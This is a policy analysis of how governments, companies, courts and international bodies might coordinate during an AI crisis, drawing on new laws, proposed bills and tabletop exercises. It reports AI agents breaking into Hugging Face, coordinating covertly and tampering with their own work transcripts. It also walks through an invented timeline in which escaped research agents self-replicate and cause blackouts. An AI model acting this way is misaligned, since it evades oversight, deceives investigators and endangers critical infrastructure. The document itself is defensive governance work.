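In a crisis, someone has to recognise the emergency, decide which agencies should act and settle their disagreements. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the American government's work on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, and that its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) also lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the office that manages federal employees as members.

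The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility, so the report is due in February 2027. It is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. By 16 October it had started work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

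This arrangement puts intelligence, defence, finance and consumer protection in one group, which should help in a crisis that affects all four. But Trump wants the Force both to keep America in the lead and to protect all Americans, and those aims would conflict if safety required a pause. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so it can get decisions quickly but offers little protection against a president who misuses AI.

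Its power over companies is uncertain too. A few days before announcing it, Trump said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord, which Fortune describes as effectively letting the industry police itself. Unless the law requires incident reports, a company that isn't sure whether an event counts as an incident can choose not to report it.

In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a November 2026 statement from his office. As chair, he can settle disputes between departments immediately. However, the committee may have to work for some time without new powers over AI companies. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

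### Laws on AI used inside companies

Laws can give officials information and powers before they need them. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

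The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so a model used only for a company's own research may fall outside it. The act's voluntary code of practice gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies have to measure. A developer in California, for example, could describe its internal risks in general terms without saying how much of its research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues want companies to report figures on automation and progress, how they decide to give an AI system a bigger role in research, and who oversees the system afterwards. They would apply the strictest rules only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or above some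 threshold of ability.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. According to the publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in other ways:

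- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others, and it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

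The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with an intelligence explosion, because it covers work inside companies and the pace of progress. Requiring approval before release would do little to stop a company that kept its best systems for its own research.

Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, it would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power is much weaker than Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests, because an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe.

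Legal deadlines that seem short today would cover a great deal of change if AI progress were ten times faster.

| Process | Time allowed | Equivalent progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident report in New York** | 72 hours | 1 month |
| **Incident report in California** | 15 days | 5 months |
| **Summary of internal risks in California** | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| **The Super Intelligence Force's report** | 120 days | 3.3 years |
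| **Start of most measures in the SAFE AI Act** | 18 months | 15 years |

Chan and colleagues' central estimates imply that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half after AI took over all AI research. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on the day AI took over that research, most of its measures would start only around the time progress became that fast. Lawmakers could shorten that delay by letting the regulator collect reports at once and write its more detailed rules later.

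### Companies and data centres

AI companies will usually be the first to notice a dangerous system and the first able to stop it. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) recommends that frontier developers and cloud providers have staff dedicated to AI risk, set up a formal way to pass warnings to senior managers, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A small company that only uses AI could start with a list of its AI tools, a named executive in charge of them, and a way for staff to override important decisions the tools make.

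But a developer's own records may not be enough. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 of them were supposed to be working separately. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. Those transcripts could have misled investigators who relied on them. The agents would have had more difficulty deceiving an outside auditor who kept separate copies.

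Chan and colleagues suggest placing such auditors inside some AI companies permanently, much as federal examiners work inside the largest American banks. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic was a limited version of this, but METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. An auditor with legal powers could pass such evidence to a regulator without making it public.

Auditors who work on site may still fail to act. Federal examiners at Wells Fargo knew by early 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints over the bank's sales practices. Staff went on to open millions of accounts without customers' permission, and regulators didn't fine the bank until 2016. Auditors who spend years at the same company can also start to see things the way its staff do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one power plant, and an AI regulator could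 set a similar limit for auditors at AI companies.

Chan and colleagues also want governments, developers and data-centre operators to prepare ways of pausing particular AI research projects. An operator would need to know whose order to obey and which of its computers were running the research, since others might be serving hospitals or banks. It would also need to save the system's state so that the work could resume later. The organisations could then practise the procedure.

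It makes sense to require much less evidence for a short pause than for a long one, because a short pause would be fairly cheap. If a project used 100,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour, stopping it for two days would waste $9.6 million. Stopping it for 90 days would waste $432 million, and the company would also lose ground to its rivals.

Operators may still be reluctant to act against their customers. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and have invested in it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. A clear legal duty to obey valid orders would help, because operators that complied wouldn't have to fear a lawsuit or an angry customer.

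### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When nobody has settled who controls a model after a company delivers it, the company and the government can end up in a dispute, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did. The Pentagon refused to rule out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Courts have disagreed about whether it could do so. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October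 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

This complicates an integrated response. The court treated a developer's ability to correct its model or switch it off as a danger, but that ability could also be a safeguard if the developer discovers a hidden flaw. Generals still have good reason not to want a supplier to have that power in the middle of a battle.

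The dispute also concerns checks on power. If a company can refuse to help with mass surveillance, such surveillance becomes harder, but unelected executives can also restrict an elected government. Congress could reduce this problem by deciding which military uses are lawful. It could also require developers to report faults to a named officer, who would decide whether to switch the model off, and have an independent inspector review that decision. Until Congress acts, a company and a government department could both believe they have the final say in an emergency.

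### Working with other countries

An AI system that escapes in one country can reach computers in another within seconds. No international body can currently inspect AI companies or order them to stop. In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a series of government meetings on AI, but neither deals with military uses. The UN Security Council can give binding orders, though the United States and China can each veto them.

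Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes the United States, China and the European Union. But it works by consensus and can't force its members to keep their promises, so the compact would initially depend on countries passing their own laws.

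An international agreement to disclose AI incidents would be especially useful. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of such accidents. An escaped AI system might leave nothing as obvious as radiation for a neighbouring country to detect, so a duty to report would matter even more.

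Washington and Beijing would also need a way to talk during a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants in all four runs said they would need China's cooperation against a rogue AI. They wanted a private channel set up beforehand, so that officials on each side would already know each other and understand the threat.

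A channel between governments works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Governments could make an AI channel easier to use by agreeing on a short standard message in advance. The sender would use it to report that it had lost control of a system, describe how to recognise that system, and state that this was not an attack. A government might still hesitate to send the message, because it would be admitting a serious weakness to a rival.

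Countries without frontier developers have less influence, but some have data centres that they can order to disconnect a system. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. These countries can also prepare for crises that begin elsewhere. In spring 2025, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office helped run a full-day exercise on possible AI crises with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

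### Courts, local services and the public

Courts would have to check whether a government was using its emergency powers lawfully. They can act fairly quickly. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A judge ruled against him after three weeks, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure after 55 days.

If AI progress became ten times faster, what now takes 18 months would take 55 days. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day, but they would need technical advice from someone other than the government or the company involved. A court could appoint experts in advance and arrange for them to see secret evidence.

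Local governments and infrastructure operators would do most of the practical work, such as keeping water running and moving patients from a hospital without power. They also have information that national leaders need. Smith and colleagues note that the American government would have to learn from the owners of affected networks what a rogue AI was doing. Every operator should therefore know whom to call at any hour, and should already have the authority to disconnect a dangerous system without waiting for a reply.

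Businesses can influence developers before a crisis. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that large customers, investors and insurers should reward safer developers. For example, a hospital group could refuse to buy AI from a company that didn't allow outside audits. This would work less well during an intelligence explosion, when a developer's most valuable systems might be ones it kept for its own use.

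Civil society groups can help expose abuse if they get the AI tools that Chan and colleagues want them to have. A group of lawyers might use one to search thousands of government contracts for evidence of secret surveillance. Governments and companies would still have to publish enough information for the search to find anything.

Officials also need to decide what to ask of the public. In two runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, some participants wanted people to destroy machines that a rogue AI might control. Others warned that the public could destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. In a separate series of exercises, European officials preferred giving specific, practical advice to the people most at risk over issuing broad warnings. For instance, telling hospitals to disconnect a particular model of pump would be more useful than telling everyone to be careful.

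### What crisis exercises found

Much of the evidence on how officials might respond comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. A typical session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, many of whom play senior members of the US National Security Council. They respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then learn how it has developed, usually for the worse, and respond again. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in the project's first year or so.

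In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyber attack takes over vehicles, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants have to guess who is responsible until a week later, when they learn that it was AI agents outside anyone's control. They would have prepared for war if China was responsible, but sought China's help if it was terrorists or a rogue AI. They couldn't easily do both, so guessing wrong could have ruined the response.

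They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening military communications. But they didn't know which machines the government could switch off, or whether it could do so without switching off everything else.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis exercise in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have built it already and asks for government support. Participants who feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Neither group had a reliable way to check the company's claim.

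*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions on a scenario in which a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants considered better biological surveillance and early warning the most urgent need.

The largest set of results, from 26 sessions on economic and social disruption, came out in November 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) reports that AGI could cause disruption faster than the government could deal with it using any tool it now has. In nearly every session, players feared that whole categories of workers would lose their jobs and overwhelm existing safety nets. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in April 2020, when pandemic unemployment claims were too much for New Jersey's old computers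 and the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

European governments have similar weaknesses. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one session each with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals carry out cyber attacks using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has government backing. The officials hadn't agreed beforehand when such attacks would become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also depended on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

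Then a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials can no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company, and international negotiations are too slow to help.

| Exercise | Sessions | What participants most clearly lacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot Insurgency** | 4 | A fast way to find out who was responsible, and to switch off selected machines |
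| **Two Moonshots** | 6 | A way to check claims about AGI |
| **Viral Uplift** | 10 | Early warning of biological threats |
| **Economic and social disruption** | 26 | Safety nets that could cope with sudden job losses |
| **European cyber misuse** | 3 | Agreed thresholds and independent testing |

These results show what informed people think they would need, but RAND chose the crises, so its exercises naturally revealed gaps in dealing with those crises. The participants also weren't always the people who would be in charge. In the four Robot Insurgency sessions, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. It is still notable that officials in both Washington and Europe found they couldn't independently check what a company told them.

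### An illustration of a failed response

The following timeline is invented, but it includes several problems that came up in the exercises. An American developer's research agents escape, and each organisation responds in a way that seems reasonable from its own point of view.

| Time | What happens | Where coordination breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| **Hour 0** | The agents copy themselves to rented servers at two cloud companies, one of them abroad | An engineer sees an alert and takes the transfer for a routine backup |
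| **Hour 8** | The developer discovers the escape and stops the agents it can still reach | Its lawyers decide that nobody is in imminent danger, so they have 15 days to report it |
| **Hour 20** | Power fails in parts of two American states | Grid operators report a suspected foreign attack to an agency that knows nothing about the escape |
| **Hour 30** | The president's advisers meet, and several suspect China | The armed forces go on higher alert |
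| **Hour 36** | Power also fails in a Chinese province | Chinese leaders suspect an American attack and don't answer a call from Washington |
| **Hour 48** | The developer connects the power failures with its agents and calls the White House | Officials can't check the developer's account, and some think China is still involved |
| **Day 3** | Washington asks both cloud companies to stop the agents | The American company can't separate them from hospital systems, and the foreign one waits for its own government |
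| **Day 7** | Both cloud companies have isolated the agents, but copies have spread elsewhere | Vague public warnings lead some people to destroy equipment that engineers need |

The most damaging delay lasts from hour 8 to hour 48, when the developer knows about the escape and the grid operators know about the power failures, but nobody connects the two. Suppose there are 10 escaped agents at hour 8 and their number doubles every eight hours. By hour 48, there are 320. If the developer had called a shared emergency centre at hour 8 and the cloud companies had isolated the agents by hour 24, there would have been only 40.

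A shared centre needs no new technology, but companies need a reason to contact it early. Pilots in the United States can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator usually doesn't punish them for it. A similar rule could protect AI companies that report incidents quickly and impose heavy penalties on those that hide them.

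Better coordination wouldn't always be enough. If the agents doubled every hour, there would be more than 600,000 of them by hour 24, assuming they could find enough computers. The response would then depend on measures already in place, such as networks that block unauthorised transfers automatically.

### Central command or shared responsibility

A central command could have prevented several mistakes in this example, because one office would have received both reports and one person could have spoken to Beijing. Predd and colleagues found that participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Leaders in a real crisis would probably feel the same pressure.

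Those procedures also prevent abuse. If a single office could pause any company's research, the official in charge could punish a critic or help a favoured company get ahead. The office could also be wrong, and nobody else would have the power to correct it in time.

Sharing the power doesn't have to make a response much less reliable. Suppose five independent bodies each assess whether there is an emergency. Each recognises a real one 80% of the time and wants a pause 5% of the time when there is no emergency, whether by mistake or for political reasons.

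| Who can order a pause | Chance of a pause in a real emergency | Chance of a pause when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| **One central body** | 80% | 5% |
| **Any one of the five** | 99.97% | 23% |
| **Any two of the five** | 99% | 2% |
| **All five together** | 33% | Almost zero |

Under these assumptions, requiring any two of the five bodies to agree works better than central command in both respects. If all five had to agree, the system would miss most emergencies. The five might include a regulator, an intelligence agency and a technical institute outside the government.

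The advantage depends on all five being independent. They could all make the same mistake if they relied on the same report from a developer, and they might all give in to the same pressure if the president could dismiss the head of each one. The Super Intelligence Force brings several agencies together, but its leaders all answer to one president, so it can't provide this kind of check by itself.

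Requiring a second body to approve a pause would delay it. One solution would be to let a single official pause a project for 48 hours, after which the pause would end unless the second body approved it. The official could still abuse this power by ordering one pause after another, so the law would have to limit how often the same project could be paused.

Other tasks can be divided in a similar way, with one organisation responsible for acting first and another for checking what it does.

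| Task | Who acts first | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticing dangerous behaviour in AI research** | The developer | Auditors inside the company |
| **Pausing research** | The data-centre operator, on an official's order | A second body within 48 hours, and then a court |
| **Finding out who is responsible for an attack** | Intelligence agencies, with help from AI companies | An independent technical institute |
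| **Keeping essential services running** | Infrastructure operators and local governments | National regulators |
| **Contacting other governments** | The president's or prime minister's office | The legislature, afterwards if necessary |
| **Advising the public** | Emergency services and health agencies | Journalists and civil groups |

Governments could begin some of this without new laws. Within weeks, they could agree on emergency contacts, choose the signs that would trigger a meeting and hold an exercise with the main cloud companies. Compulsory audits and pauses would need legislation, which takes much longer. A government that waited for an intelligence explosion before drafting that legislation would probably have to rely on whatever companies volunteered to do.
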